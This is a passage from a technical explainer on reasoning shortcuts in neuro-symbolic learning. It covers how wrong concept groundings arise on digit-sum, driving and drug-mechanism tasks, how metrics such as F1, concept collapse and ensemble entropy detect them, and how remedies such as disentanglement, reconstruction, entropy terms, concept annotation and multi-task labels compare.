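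The padding is Xu's own construction, and Xu does not claim that the published counts are wrong. Another simple translation, which tags each value with its property, also gives 0%. The criticism applies to the definition of symmetry, not to the uniqueness check, which works by direct search. But the figure of 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts for CLE4EVR must also depend on some translation into a shared set of values, which Takemura, Inoue and Nishino do not describe.

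An unexplained share of 0% does not make a task safe. Xu trained 20 models on the CLE4EVR rule with artificial, deliberately noisy inputs. On 30,000 positive test cases, the models gave 20,223 wrong descriptions that still led to the right label. Relabellings connect all of these descriptions to the correct ones, as they must when the unexplained share is 0%.

Relabellings of values also do not cover some familiar shortcuts. For example, a model can swap the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", because either one alone entails "stop". Exchanging "yes" and "no" for both concepts also turns "red light only" into "pedestrian only" and vice versa. But it turns "both" into "neither", which entails "go", so this exchange is not a symmetry of the rule.

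Xu found a defect in the driving rules that rsbench supplies. The rules allow driving forward for three reasons: a green light, traffic to follow, or a clear road. But whenever the rules do not require a stop, the road counts as clear, so the concept "follow" never affects the label. Xu confirmed this for all 2²⁰ combinations of the independent concepts. A network therefore cannot learn what "follow" means from scenes labelled under these rules, however many it is trained on.

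### Why zero hides errors

Xu also trained ordinary digit readers to see where their mistakes would leave the label unchanged. Ten networks learned from sums and ten from products. Each network trained on 6,000 random pairs of images with a different random seed, and the same network read both images in a pair. The test set had 2,000 pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations of digits. The table gives the totals for each group.

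| Task | Both digits right | Digits wrong, label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |

The product was 0 in all 94 cases. Forty-nine of the possible sums and products can come from more than one pair of digits. Of these, the product 0 is the only one whose pairs the per-position relabellings do not connect. No such errors occurred in 34,800 tests of the other 48.

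The explanation is that a zero makes the other digit irrelevant. If the network recognises the zero in 0 × 3 but reads the 3 as a 7, the product is still 0. For a product of 12, the network would have to misread both digits in a matching way, for example 2 and 6 as 3 and 4. The training loss has the same blind spot. If p and q are the probabilities that the two images show a zero, then

P(product = 0) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

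The slope in q is 1 − p. When the network is 99% sure that the first image is a zero, the slope is only 0.01, so the example provides almost no training signal about the second image.

To confirm that this property of zero was responsible, Xu relabelled the digits so that 7 took the role of zero in the multiplication rule. The retrained networks made 33 errors that left the label unchanged, and in all of them the result was 7.

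These errors, which Xu calls shortcuts, are isolated misreadings rather than a wrong grounding. Multiplication over all digit pairs has no reasoning shortcuts when one network reads both images, and these networks recognised nearly every digit. Even in a simulation where each network misread digits independently at its usual rates, 99.9% of the label-preserving errors fell at 0. The match with the symmetry analysis is therefore weak evidence that symmetries predict where training fails.

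The trained networks made 9.4 such errors per seed, compared with 6.2 in the simulation, and Xu suggests that training accounts for the difference. But the network classifies each image separately, so its output for one image cannot depend on whether the other is a zero. All ten seeds used the same test pairs, and a likelier explanation is that the images paired with zeros happened to be harder than average.

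In a variant with separate networks for the left and right images, one pair of networks trained on sums read (2, 7) as (7, 2). This was the only label-preserving error at any of the 48 other values, but it shows that the symmetry analysis does not guarantee that those values are free of errors.

### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that training selects

Xu distinguishes between the alternatives that symmetries permit, those that an architecture can produce and those that training selects. For instance, if one network reads both digits, a relabelling has to treat both digits alike, so it cannot connect (1, 1) with (0, 2), although both sum to 2. Under this stricter definition, 13 of the 49 sums and products have unconnected pairs, but 12 of those 13 produced no label-preserving errors in 12,000 tests.

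Counts of whole concept maps don't show how likely training is to produce each map either. If training on the even and odd sums produced one of the 36 fitting maps at random, about one run in 36 would learn the right digits, but in practice DeepProbLog tends to learn the one that maps 4 to 9.

A positive count is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn, but a developer can use the list of fitting maps to decide which data to collect. For the even and odd sums, adding examples of 4 + 3 = 7 rules out all 35 shortcuts, because the correct map is the only fitting one that reads those two digits as numbers that add up to 7. Adding examples of 4 + 9 = 13 instead would leave five shortcuts.

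## How can wrong concepts be detected in a trained model?

Counting the fitting maps shows which wrong concepts a model could learn, but finding out which ones it did learn requires examining the trained model. Label accuracy can't reveal them, because a shortcut produces the right labels by definition, and neither can the model's confidence in its labels. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* reports a test on MNIST-Half, the addition task with only four training sums. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks all got at least 90% of the labels right, and their label confidence was off by only one or two percentage points on average, but they got only about 43% of the concepts right.

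### Scoring concepts against annotations

If some test images have concept annotations, a developer can calculate how often the predicted concepts are correct. This accuracy can be misleadingly high when a concept is rare. If 5% of images show a pedestrian, a model that never reports one is right 95% of the time.

The F1 score avoids this problem. It combines precision (the share of the model's "pedestrian" reports that are correct) with recall (the share of real pedestrians that the model reports):

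F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that never predicts a pedestrian has an F1 of 0 for that concept. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

A confusion matrix also shows what the model mistakes for what. Suppose one network reads the digits 0 to 3 and trains on 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The first two sums determine 0 and 3, but the network can still swap 1 and 2. With 25 test images of each digit, a network that has learned the swap gives this matrix:

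| True digit | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The network gets every training sum right and every 1 and 2 wrong. Its concept accuracy is 50%, and so is its macro F1.

Another network could fit the same sums by reading 1 as 0 and 2 as 3. Its accuracy is also 50%, but it uses only two of its four outputs. The benchmark suite rsbench includes a measure of this fault, concept collapse, which Marconato and colleagues define as

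collapse = 1 − p/m

where m is the number of concept values in the matrix and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. The merging network has a collapse of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapping network has a collapse of 0, although every concept affected by its shortcut is wrong. A high score is thus a warning, but a score of zero doesn't clear a model.

Stray errors can also hide a collapse, because an output counts as used even if the network predicts it only once. If the merging network misclassifies one 0 as a 1, its measured collapse falls to 0.25, even though its concepts have become slightly worse.

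### Single concepts and combinations

A developer can make these matrices for single concepts or for combinations of concepts. For the merged driving model, the single-concept matrices show that it predicts too many red lights and no pedestrians. Only the matrix of combinations shows that the extra red lights are predicted where there are pedestrians.

Combinations of concepts also matter when measuring collapse. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that, on the even and odd digit sums, a network that sees both images at once can answer (8, 2) for every pair that adds up to 10. If it also answers (0, 6) for every sum of 6 and (4, 8) for every sum of 12, it uses five of the ten digits, which is a collapse of 50%. The familiar shortcut that reads even digits as odd ones has the same score. But the training data contain 16 ordered pairs, of which this network predicts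 only three and the shortcut eight, so their collapse scores over combinations are 81% and 50%. The network scores higher because it recognises only the sum of each pair, whereas the shortcut still distinguishes the even digits from one another.

A full matrix for all 21 driving concepts would be far too large, so the matrix can cover only the combinations that occur in the test data.

All these scores require annotations, but far fewer than training would. If a model correctly reads ten randomly chosen images of lone pedestrians, it is unlikely to misread more than about a quarter of such images, because a model with a higher error rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. This test provides no evidence about how the model reads pedestrians at red lights. If the model's learned concepts have no names, someone must first match them to the annotations.

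### Other reasons for a low score

A low concept score can result from a shortcut or from failed training. If the model's predicted labels are also wrong, training may have failed, as it did for several systems in Takemura and Inoue's comparison. One control is to run the same model on a task without shortcuts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses addition over all digit pairs, which works as long as the network processes each digit separately.

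A model may also get a concept wrong because it is hard to see, like a distant traffic light at night. To find out how much of the error comes from this, a developer can train the same network directly on concept annotations. If even that model misses most traffic lights, the rules are not the main problem. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) includes such a fully supervised model as an upper bound in its experiments.

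### Comparing models without annotations

A developer can check for shortcuts without any concept annotations by training several models from different random starting points until all predict the labels well, then comparing their concepts on the same images. If the task has no shortcuts, models that fit the labels perfectly must agree on the concepts. Systematic disagreement therefore shows that the labels don't determine the concepts, but not which model, if any, is right.

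Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring the disagreement by averaging the models' concept probabilities and calculating the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c | x) ln p̄(c | x), where p̄ is the average over the models

If one model is certain that an image shows a lone pedestrian and another is certain that it shows a lone red light, the average is one half each and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both are certain of the same answer, the entropy is 0. But two models that are each undecided between the two answers also give 0.69. The entropy of the average is the sum of two parts:

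H(p̄) = average of H(pⱼ) + average of KL(pⱼ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the models' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement, so a developer should look at the second.

A single model's confidence can't replace this comparison. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that a predictor that treats its concepts as independent settles on one of several equally good assignments without evidence for preferring it to the others.

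The comparison works well when training is about equally likely to find each solution. For example, if the four solutions in the DeepProbLog coin experiment are equally likely, the chance that five successful runs all find the same one is 1 in 256.

Comparing separately trained networks is a poor way to detect wrong concepts when training favours one shortcut. The networks can then learn the same wrong concepts, so their agreement is no evidence that the concepts are correct. *BEARS* tests ordinary ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. If the networks had learned different shortcuts, averaging would have made the concept predictions much less confident and so reduced their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MNIST-Half, this error fell by only 7% for DeepProbLog, 10% for the Semantic Loss and 1% for Logic Tensor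 Networks. Most of the networks had probably learned the same wrong digits, even though their training included a term meant to make them differ.

### The rsbench tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 to let researchers test concept quality on common tasks. The suite provides adjustable datasets, the measures above, and the counting program countrss. Its main tasks cover arithmetic, logic and driving.

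| Task | Input | Concepts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums (MNIST-Half, even and odd sums) | Two handwritten digits | The digits | Their sum |
| MNLogic | Images of zeros and ones | The bits | Value of a logical formula |
| Kandinsky | Three pictures of three coloured shapes each | Shapes and colours | Whether the third picture follows the same rules as the first two |
| CLE4EVR | Two rendered objects | Colour, shape, material and size | Whether the objects satisfy a rule |
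| BDD-OIA | Real dashcam images | 21 road features | Which of four actions are safe |
| SDD-OIA | Rendered street scenes | The same 21 features | The same four actions |

Bortolotti and colleagues tested both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models and concluded that neither kind reliably learns good concepts. *BEARS* reports the gap between label and concept scores on two of these tasks. On MNIST-Half, the scores were 90% and 43%, as described above. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog reached a macro F1 of 72% for the labels and 34% for the concepts.

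The driving result is harder to interpret. The model's predicted labels are far from perfect, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of a shortcut. Some of the 21 features may also be hard to see in a dashcam image. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* uses an audited version of the data with only six concepts and a choice between "stop" and "forward".

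On MNIST-Half, a model that classifies every 1 correctly can still be wrong when it outputs "1". One of the two shortcuts classifies 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. It has perfect recall for the digit 1, but if all digits are equally common, half of the images it classifies as 1 are 3s. This may be why *BEARS* treats 0 as the only digit that shortcuts leave unaffected.

Label accuracy on a shifted test set can be enough to expose a shortcut. When the three systems in *BEARS* had to add pairs of digits missing from the MNIST-Half training data, their label accuracy dropped almost to zero. Their concept accuracy stayed at about 40%, so they were not reading digits much worse than before, but the new sums turned their existing errors into wrong labels.

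This test needs only new labels, but it requires combinations that the training data lacked. In the small driving task, the training data already contain every combination, so a developer must change the rule instead, for example by adding the emergency exception. A lower score is then ambiguous evidence of wrong concepts, because a new rule can also lower the scores of networks without built-in rules.

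### Drug mechanisms

Most of this evidence comes from images, but DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, found a related fault in drug research. Their knowledge graph, a network of known facts, links 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes such as inflammation. The MARS system predicts which processes a drug affects and by what mechanism. It trains an agent to walk through this graph from the drug to the process in at most four steps.

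The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a correct process and a bonus if its path follows one of six rules for plausible mechanisms. In one rule, the drug activates a protein, which interacts with a second protein that takes part in the process. At the initial settings, a path that follows a rule earns at least 3.5 times as much as one that doesn't.

Most successful paths didn't follow the rules. They went from the drug to a process it was known to affect, then to another drug that affects the same process, and then to another effect of that second drug. Such a path can produce a sensible guess, but it doesn't explain how the drug works, and it is useless for a new compound with no known effects.

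DeLong and colleagues traced the problem to some nodes having many more links than others. Interactions between proteins make up 90% of the links, and the agent had trouble navigating them. To test this explanation, they shuffled the links while keeping the number at each node the same. The shuffled graph no longer described real biology, but the prediction scores barely changed.

DeLong and colleagues also re-examined PoLo, an earlier system whose most common path matched one of its rules. Its developers had taken this match as a sign that the rules were guiding the agent. DeLong and colleagues removed all rules of that kind, including the matching one, and retrained PoLo. It still used the same path most often and scored about as well as before (0.43 against 0.40). An explanation that matches a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule influenced training.

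The next table compares the ordinary score with one that counts only predictions whose paths follow a rule. Both are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a correct answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, ½ if second, and so on. DeLong and colleagues cut the protein interactions from about 87,000 to 10,000 for this test. MINERVA is a similar agent that trains without rules, and the simple version of MARS gives no credit for partly following a rule.

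| System | All predictions | Rule-following predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.450 | 0.137 |
| MARS, simple version | 0.433 | 0.229 |
| MARS, full version | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| PoLo | 0.387 | 0.198 |

MINERVA would rank first on the ordinary score, even though it makes the least use of plausible mechanisms. On the smaller graph, the full version of MARS also found the documented mechanism for all 33 test pairs that had one, and shuffling the links now reduced its scores sharply. These results depend on discarding almost nine-tenths of the protein interactions.

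DeLong and colleagues call the original fault a reasoning shortcut, but it differs from a wrong grounding because every node in the graph stands for the right drug or protein. It is more like the fault in the question-answering system that found the right answer without identifying the goalkeeper's father. It is also harder to judge than a network's misreading of a 2 as a 3, which is plainly wrong, because DeLong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether every path outside their rules is a shortcut.

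### How common are shortcuts?

Researchers have found reasoning shortcuts in many neuro-symbolic benchmarks, including arithmetic, visual logic and driving tasks. These results don't show how common shortcuts are in neuro-symbolic models generally, because rsbench deliberately collects tasks that allow them, and datasets such as MNIST-Half leave out most digit pairs. BDD-OIA is the only task in rsbench with real photographs of roads.

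Researchers know much less about deployed systems. Directly measuring how often shortcuts occur in them would require concept annotations, and developers often choose neuro-symbolic training because they lack such annotations.

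## Can shortcuts be removed without labelling concepts?

A developer without concept annotations can still change the network's architecture or its training objective. Marconato and colleagues discuss five such remedies in their survey: disentangled extractors, reconstruction, contrastive learning, entropy maximisation and smoothing. In the toy addition task with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, sixty readings of the four digits fit both sums, and none of the five remedies singles out the correct one.

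### Disentangled extractors

A disentangled extractor predicts each object's concepts from that object alone. In digit addition, the same network classifies each image separately, so it cannot swap the two digits or classify a 4 differently depending on the digit next to it.

Using a shared digit reader helps only if the same digit occurs in several examples. In the toy task, each digit occurs in just one example, so an extractor that sees both images at once has 60 maps that fit the data, as many as a shared digit reader. If the data also contain 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the extractor can assign a pair of digits to each example separately, which gives 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 maps, while the shared digit reader has only one.

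In the 2023 experiment that trained DeepProbLog on every pair of digits, Marconato and colleagues also included two other systems and the XOR of three bits. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 30 near-perfect models that had learned a shortcut.

| Task | Extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three bits | unrestricted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
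| XOR of three bits | disentangled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit addition | unrestricted | 96.7 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Digit addition | disentangled | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exhaustive data did not prevent shortcuts in the unrestricted extractors. The zeros for the disentangled models are less surprising, since these tasks have no shortcuts for a shared reader and the experiment kept only models that fit the labels. The experiment doesn't show how often disentangled models failed to fit the labels.

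The XOR result also depends on treating all three bits alike. The appendix writes a single map for them, which implies shared weights. Such a map can only flip all three bits together, which changes the label. Separate maps would bring shortcuts back, because a model could flip any two bits without changing the label. Digit addition is safer, because even with separate networks for the left and right images, 0 + 0 = 0 forces both to read zero correctly, and the sums of zero with each other digit then determine how they read the other digits.

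### Why real scenes are harder

Handwritten digits come in separate images, but a developer has to divide a road scene into objects first. This requires either hand-drawn bounding boxes, which few datasets have, or an object detector such as YOLO, whose mistakes add noise to the training data.

Some concepts don't belong to a single object. "Road clear" depends on everything in front of the car. In BDD-OIA, the dataset of dashcam images, even "pedestrian" can depend on the rest of the scene. *Right for the Right Reasons* shows two BDD-OIA frames in which people are crossing the street. The annotations list a pedestrian in the frame where the people are the reason for stopping, but not in the one where the light is red. An extractor given only the image regions containing the people could not reproduce this difference. Another frame is annotated "rider" although the rider is already far away,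 so the right answer depends on earlier frames that the model doesn't receive.

Training may also fail even when the scene is divided correctly. For the Kandinsky task, *Right for the Right Reasons* used YOLO to find each coloured shape, then classified shape and colour with separate networks. Without concept annotations, DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks got 50% of the yes-or-no labels right, no better than chance. They classified 35% to 39% of the concepts correctly, while guessing among three values would give 33%. These models never fit the labels, so the result is weak evidence about shortcuts.

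### Reconstruction

Reconstruction penalises merged digits, because the decoder, the second network that redraws the input, cannot tell which of them to draw.

In the toy task, 35 of the 36 remaining maps are shortcuts. One maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6, and the decoder only has to learn to reverse it, for example by drawing a 2 whenever it receives a 4.

The figure of 36 applies to a decoder that draws each digit from that digit's predicted value alone. A decoder that receives both values can use one to interpret the other. Suppose the extractor maps (4, 5) to (5, 4) and (3, 2) to (1, 4). The symbol 4 stands for both 5 and 2, but the decoder can draw a 5 when the other value is 5 and a 2 when it is 1. The two examples have different sums, so their predicted pairs always differ, and all 60 maps allow perfect drawings. The decoder in Marconato and colleagues' experiments draws both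 digits as one image, so it can also use the values this way.

Reconstruction is also much weaker than disentanglement when the extractor is unrestricted. For the XOR of three bits, reconstruction reduces the number of fitting maps from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. For the sum of two digits, with all pairs in the data, it reduces the number from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to about 10⁴⁹. With a shared digit reader, only one map fits in each case, even without a decoder.

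The decoder makes the model larger and harder to train, and it needs concepts that correspond to visible, separable parts of the image. To redraw a pedestrian in a dashcam photograph, it would have to separate the person from the street behind them. Marconato and colleagues consider this impractical without extra information such as object outlines.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning has a similar aim but works without a decoder. The developer makes slightly altered copies of each training image, for example by shifting a digit. An extra loss term rewards the network for giving copies of the same image the same concepts and different images different ones. This discourages the network from reading a 3 and a 5 as the same digit.

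There is no proof that this lowers the number of shortcuts. The loss compares predictions only with one another, not with the digits' true labels, so the shortcut that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 remains. It is consistent across copies and gives different digits different values.

The alterations must also preserve the concept, which a half-turn can fail to do because it makes a 6 look like a 9. The usual practice of treating all other images in a training batch as different from the current one causes another problem. In a batch of 64 images with ten equally common digits, about six of the others show the same digit as the current image, so part of the loss pushes apart images that should have the same concept.

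### Entropy maximisation

Entropy maximisation rewards a network for using all its concept values. With k concepts, it adds the term

1 − (1/k) × Σ H(p(Cᵢ)), summed over the k concepts

where p(Cᵢ) is the average prediction for concept i over a batch of images, and H is its entropy, scaled so that a uniform distribution scores 1. A network that reads every image as 0 has an entropy of 0 and pays the full penalty. Because the term looks only at the average, the network can still be certain about each individual image.

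If the four digits in the toy task are equally common, a network that reads them as four different digits has a scaled entropy of ln 4 / ln 10, or 0.60. Merging two of them lowers the entropy to 0.45. The entropy term therefore favours the 36 maps that keep the digits distinct, but it gives all 36 the same score. In the driving task, the merged model scores poorly because its "pedestrian" output never turns on, while the swapped model scores the same as the correct one.

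The entropy term still gives the correct reading of the toy data a penalty of 0.40. The network could reduce this penalty by giving some probability to the six digits that never occur, but that would make its concepts worse. Rare concepts cause the same problem. Only 116 of the 16,080 training frames in BDD-OIA are marked as containing a pedestrian, but the entropy term would be lowest if the model predicted a pedestrian in half of all frames.

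Even so, the term helped somewhat on BDD-OIA. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, it raised DeepProbLog's average F1 score for concepts from 39% to 48%, while the label score stayed at about 72%. For some labels, however, the model still predicted the same concept combination for every image.

### Smoothing

Smoothing limits how confident the extractor can be. A developer can smooth the output by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities, or by penalising extreme scores during training. Yang and colleagues use one such limit, a cap η on the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability.

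Such a limit rules out every deterministic shortcut, but it also rules out the correct map. In the driving task with green lights, six of the eight combinations entail "stop". If η is 10, the highest probability an extractor can give the true combination is 10/17 (59%), with 1/17 for each of the other seven. On a "stop" image, the probability of "stop" is then 15/17 (88%). The merged model also reaches 88% when it gives "red light only" a probability of 10/17 for a lone pedestrian. An extractor that gives all six "stop" combinations the same probability, as high as the limit allows, gives "stop" a probability of 60/62 (97%). Training on labels therefore favours an extractor that can only tell "stop" from "go".

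A weaker limit, which only caps the highest probability, has a similar gap. Marconato and colleagues point out that it still allows an even mixture of two combinations with the same label.

Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction. The reconstruction penalty averages over concept combinations drawn from the extractor's probabilities. If the true combination has a probability of at most 59%, the decoder receives a wrong one at least 41% of the time, so it cannot reconstruct the image reliably. The penalty favours concepts that carry more information about the image, and smoothing removes some of that information. Entropy maximisation avoids this conflict because it allows confident predictions for individual images.

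### A test on the even and odd sums

Marconato and colleagues compared several remedies on the even and odd digit sums, using only disentangled models. If each drawing depended on one predicted digit, reconstruction would leave two of the 36 maps that fit, the correct one and the only one-to-one shortcut. Entropy maximisation also ranks these two highest if all training pairs are equally common.

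The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, averaged over ten runs. For comparison, it includes a remedy that needs concept labels, annotating every 4 and every 9.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic Loss: labels | Semantic Loss: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
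| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Annotations | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and annotations | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and annotations | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

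Without a remedy, the models misread almost every digit while predicting up to 99% of the labels correctly. The best runs of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks predicted only three of the ten digits. Two of the 36 maps that fit all eight sums use only three digits. One of them gets every digit wrong, mapping 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 3, mapping 2, 3, 7 and 8 to 5, and mapping 4 and 9 to 7.

Reconstruction should rule out that map, because (0, 6), (6, 0) and (1, 5) all become (3, 3), and even a decoder that sees both values cannot tell which pair it started from. In practice, adding reconstruction left the concepts as bad as before and lowered the label score of Logic Tensor Networks by 22 points. A 2025 re-test in *Right for the Right Reasons* found much the same, with concept scores between 1% and 7%. Concept collapse was 70% for all three systems, so they still used only three digits. The Semantic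 Loss fit the labels almost perfectly in these runs, so a conflict with the labels can't be the whole explanation. The decoder may have got the missing information from the style variables.

Entropy maximisation improved the concepts only for Logic Tensor Networks. In the re-test, their concept score was 55% and their collapse only 8%, so they used nearly all the digits but often assigned them wrongly. Adding reconstruction gave a concept score of 61% in the re-test and 38% in the original experiment, where the best run learned the odd digits correctly but the even ones incorrectly. These are the highest scores either set of experiments reached on this benchmark without concept annotations.

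DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored close to zero with the annotations alone, although these should have been enough, since only one of the 36 maps reads both 4 and 9 correctly. Both did well once the entropy term was added, and the re-test confirmed this with concept scores of 96% and 98%. Training probably reaches the three-digit solution early. That solution satisfies the sums but gives 4 and 9 the same reading, and the annotations alone are too weak to undo it. The entropy term penalises it directly.

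The remedies may also have done worse because of how the experimenters chose the settings. They ranked settings first by label score and then by the remedy's own loss. For Logic Tensor Networks, they reduced the weight of the annotations to 0.01 because larger weights interfered with learning the sums. This procedure favours settings that leave a shortcut in place. But a developer without concept annotations would have little else to base the choice on, so the scores may fairly reflect what these remedies achieve in practice.

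The Semantic Loss never got above 62% with any combination of remedies. Its separate label layer can give the right sum even when the predicted digits don't add up to it. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this extra flexibility explains why most of the remedies had so little effect.

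## How much concept labelling or how many extra tasks are enough?

Annotating two of the four digits in the toy addition data can identify the correct reading, but none of the five remedies that avoid concept labels can. Extra rules and tasks can also remove shortcuts. The number of labels, rules or tasks a developer needs depends largely on the extractor's architecture.

### Annotating concepts

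In concept supervision, people annotate the concepts in some training images, and the network pays a penalty for predicting them wrongly. Marconato and colleagues prove that these annotations add a condition to the counting formula. Besides giving the right labels, a concept map α must now satisfy

αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every annotated combination g and every annotated concept i

In the toy task (4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with one network reading every digit), sixty maps from digits to values fit both sums. If people annotate every 4, the network must also read 5 correctly, but six readings of 3 still fit the second sum. Five of those are shortcuts, and annotating every 3 as well rules them out.

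More generally, when a shared digit reader learns from sums, annotating one digit in each group that the training sums connect is enough. The even and odd sums connect the digits into two such groups, so annotating 4 and 9 is enough there.

An unrestricted extractor needs far more annotation because it can treat each combination as a separate case. If N combinations share a label and people annotate n of them, the extractor can still map the others in

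N^(N − n)

ways. In the driving task with two concepts, the number of fitting maps falls from 27 to 9, 3 and finally 1 as people annotate one, two and all three of the "stop" combinations. Only the empty road needs no annotation, because its label already identifies it. For addition over all 100 digit pairs, the sum identifies only (0, 0) and (9, 9), so people would have to annotate the other 98 pairs.

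According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, annotating every combination can be infeasible, as it would be for the two million in the full driving task. Reconstruction slightly reduces the number needed because it prevents the model from mapping two combinations to the same one. Once all the other combinations with a given label are annotated, the last has only one possible mapping. The driving task then needs two annotated combinations instead of three, and digit addition needs 81 instead of 98.

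Restricting the extractor reduces the labelling needed much more. If each output in the driving task can respond to only one kind of object, swapping red lights and pedestrians is the only possible shortcut, and annotated images of lone pedestrians rule it out.

Labelling only the concepts that matter most can also be enough. Suppose annotators label pedestrians in every image but not red lights. Even with an unrestricted extractor, only four maps then fit. Three of them are shortcuts, which get the red light wrong only when a pedestrian is present. All three would still lead to correct ambulance decisions in an emergency, because the emergency rule depends only on pedestrians.

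These counts assume that people annotate every training image that shows a chosen combination. If they annotate only a few, a flexible network could memorise those images and keep using its shortcut on the rest.

### Adding rules

A developer can instead add a rule that separates two concepts. For the driving task, the survey suggests a rule that a red and a green light never appear together. If a pedestrian is crossing while the light is green, the swapped model would predict both a red and a green light, which the new rule forbids. Training data that contain such scenes therefore rule out the swapped model.

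When a car must stop for red lights or pedestrians, green lights don't affect the label, so a model can swap red lights and pedestrians and never report a green light. A developer could prevent this by allowing the car to go only on green. But the model could then omit red lights, because the absence of a green light would already entail "stop". Developers therefore need to check each new rule for shortcuts.

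Some tasks do not allow extra constraints. Marconato and colleagues point out, for example, that adding constraints to addition would turn it into a different operation.

### Learning several tasks at once

Multi-task learning keeps the original rule and adds a second label that depends on the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that a concept map fits all the tasks together only if it fits each one separately, so an extra task can never add shortcuts, though it may fail to remove them.

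One of the survey's two additions to the toy task is a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second. This label rules out the familiar shortcut that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 is larger than 2 but the model would read them as 1 and 4, which reverses the order. Other shortcuts remain, such as reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

The survey then recommends predicting both the sum and the product, and incorrectly states that only the correct reading fits both. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5, and swapping 2 and 3 changes neither 3 + 2 nor 3 × 2. The network can make either swap, both or neither, so four maps fit and three of them are shortcuts. Adding the comparison removes all three shortcuts.

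| Labels for the two toy examples | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 59 |
| Sum and comparison | 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 3 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 | 0 |

A third training example, the pair (4, 3) with its sum of 7 and product of 12, would also rule out both swaps. Swapping only one pair of digits changes the sum, and swapping both gives 5 and 2, whose product is 10.

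For an unrestricted extractor, extra tasks remove every shortcut only if each combination of concepts has its own combination of labels. With all 100 digit pairs in the data, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit the sum labels. Adding the product leaves about 10²⁷, because the extractor can still reverse any pair of unequal digits. Adding a comparison of the two digits leaves only one, but the three labels together identify both digits, so supplying them amounts to annotating the concepts.

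The same applies to driving. Labelling each scene again under the emergency rule would mean marking scenes with a pedestrian "stop" and all others "go", which is the same as annotating pedestrians. If all combinations of 21 yes-or-no concepts can occur, an unrestricted extractor needs at least 21 yes-or-no labels per image. Extra tasks therefore save labelling work mainly when their labels already exist, for example in old records, or when the extractor's architecture rules out most shortcuts.

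### A test with sums and products

Marconato and colleagues tested multi-task learning on MNIST-AddMul, a dataset that contains only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The same network reads both digits. Its training labels are the sums (1, 2 and 4), the products (0, 0 and 3), or both.

The sums allow one shortcut, which misreads every digit (0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4). With the products, the network must read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3. It can also read 2 as anything, because 2 appears only in a multiplication by 0. No shortcut satisfies both sets of labels. For example, the sum shortcut reads both 0 and 2 as 1, which makes their product 1 instead of 0.

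The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, in percent.

| System | Labels used in training | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | sums | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | products | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepProbLog | both | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Semantic Loss | sums | 99.5 | 0.0 |
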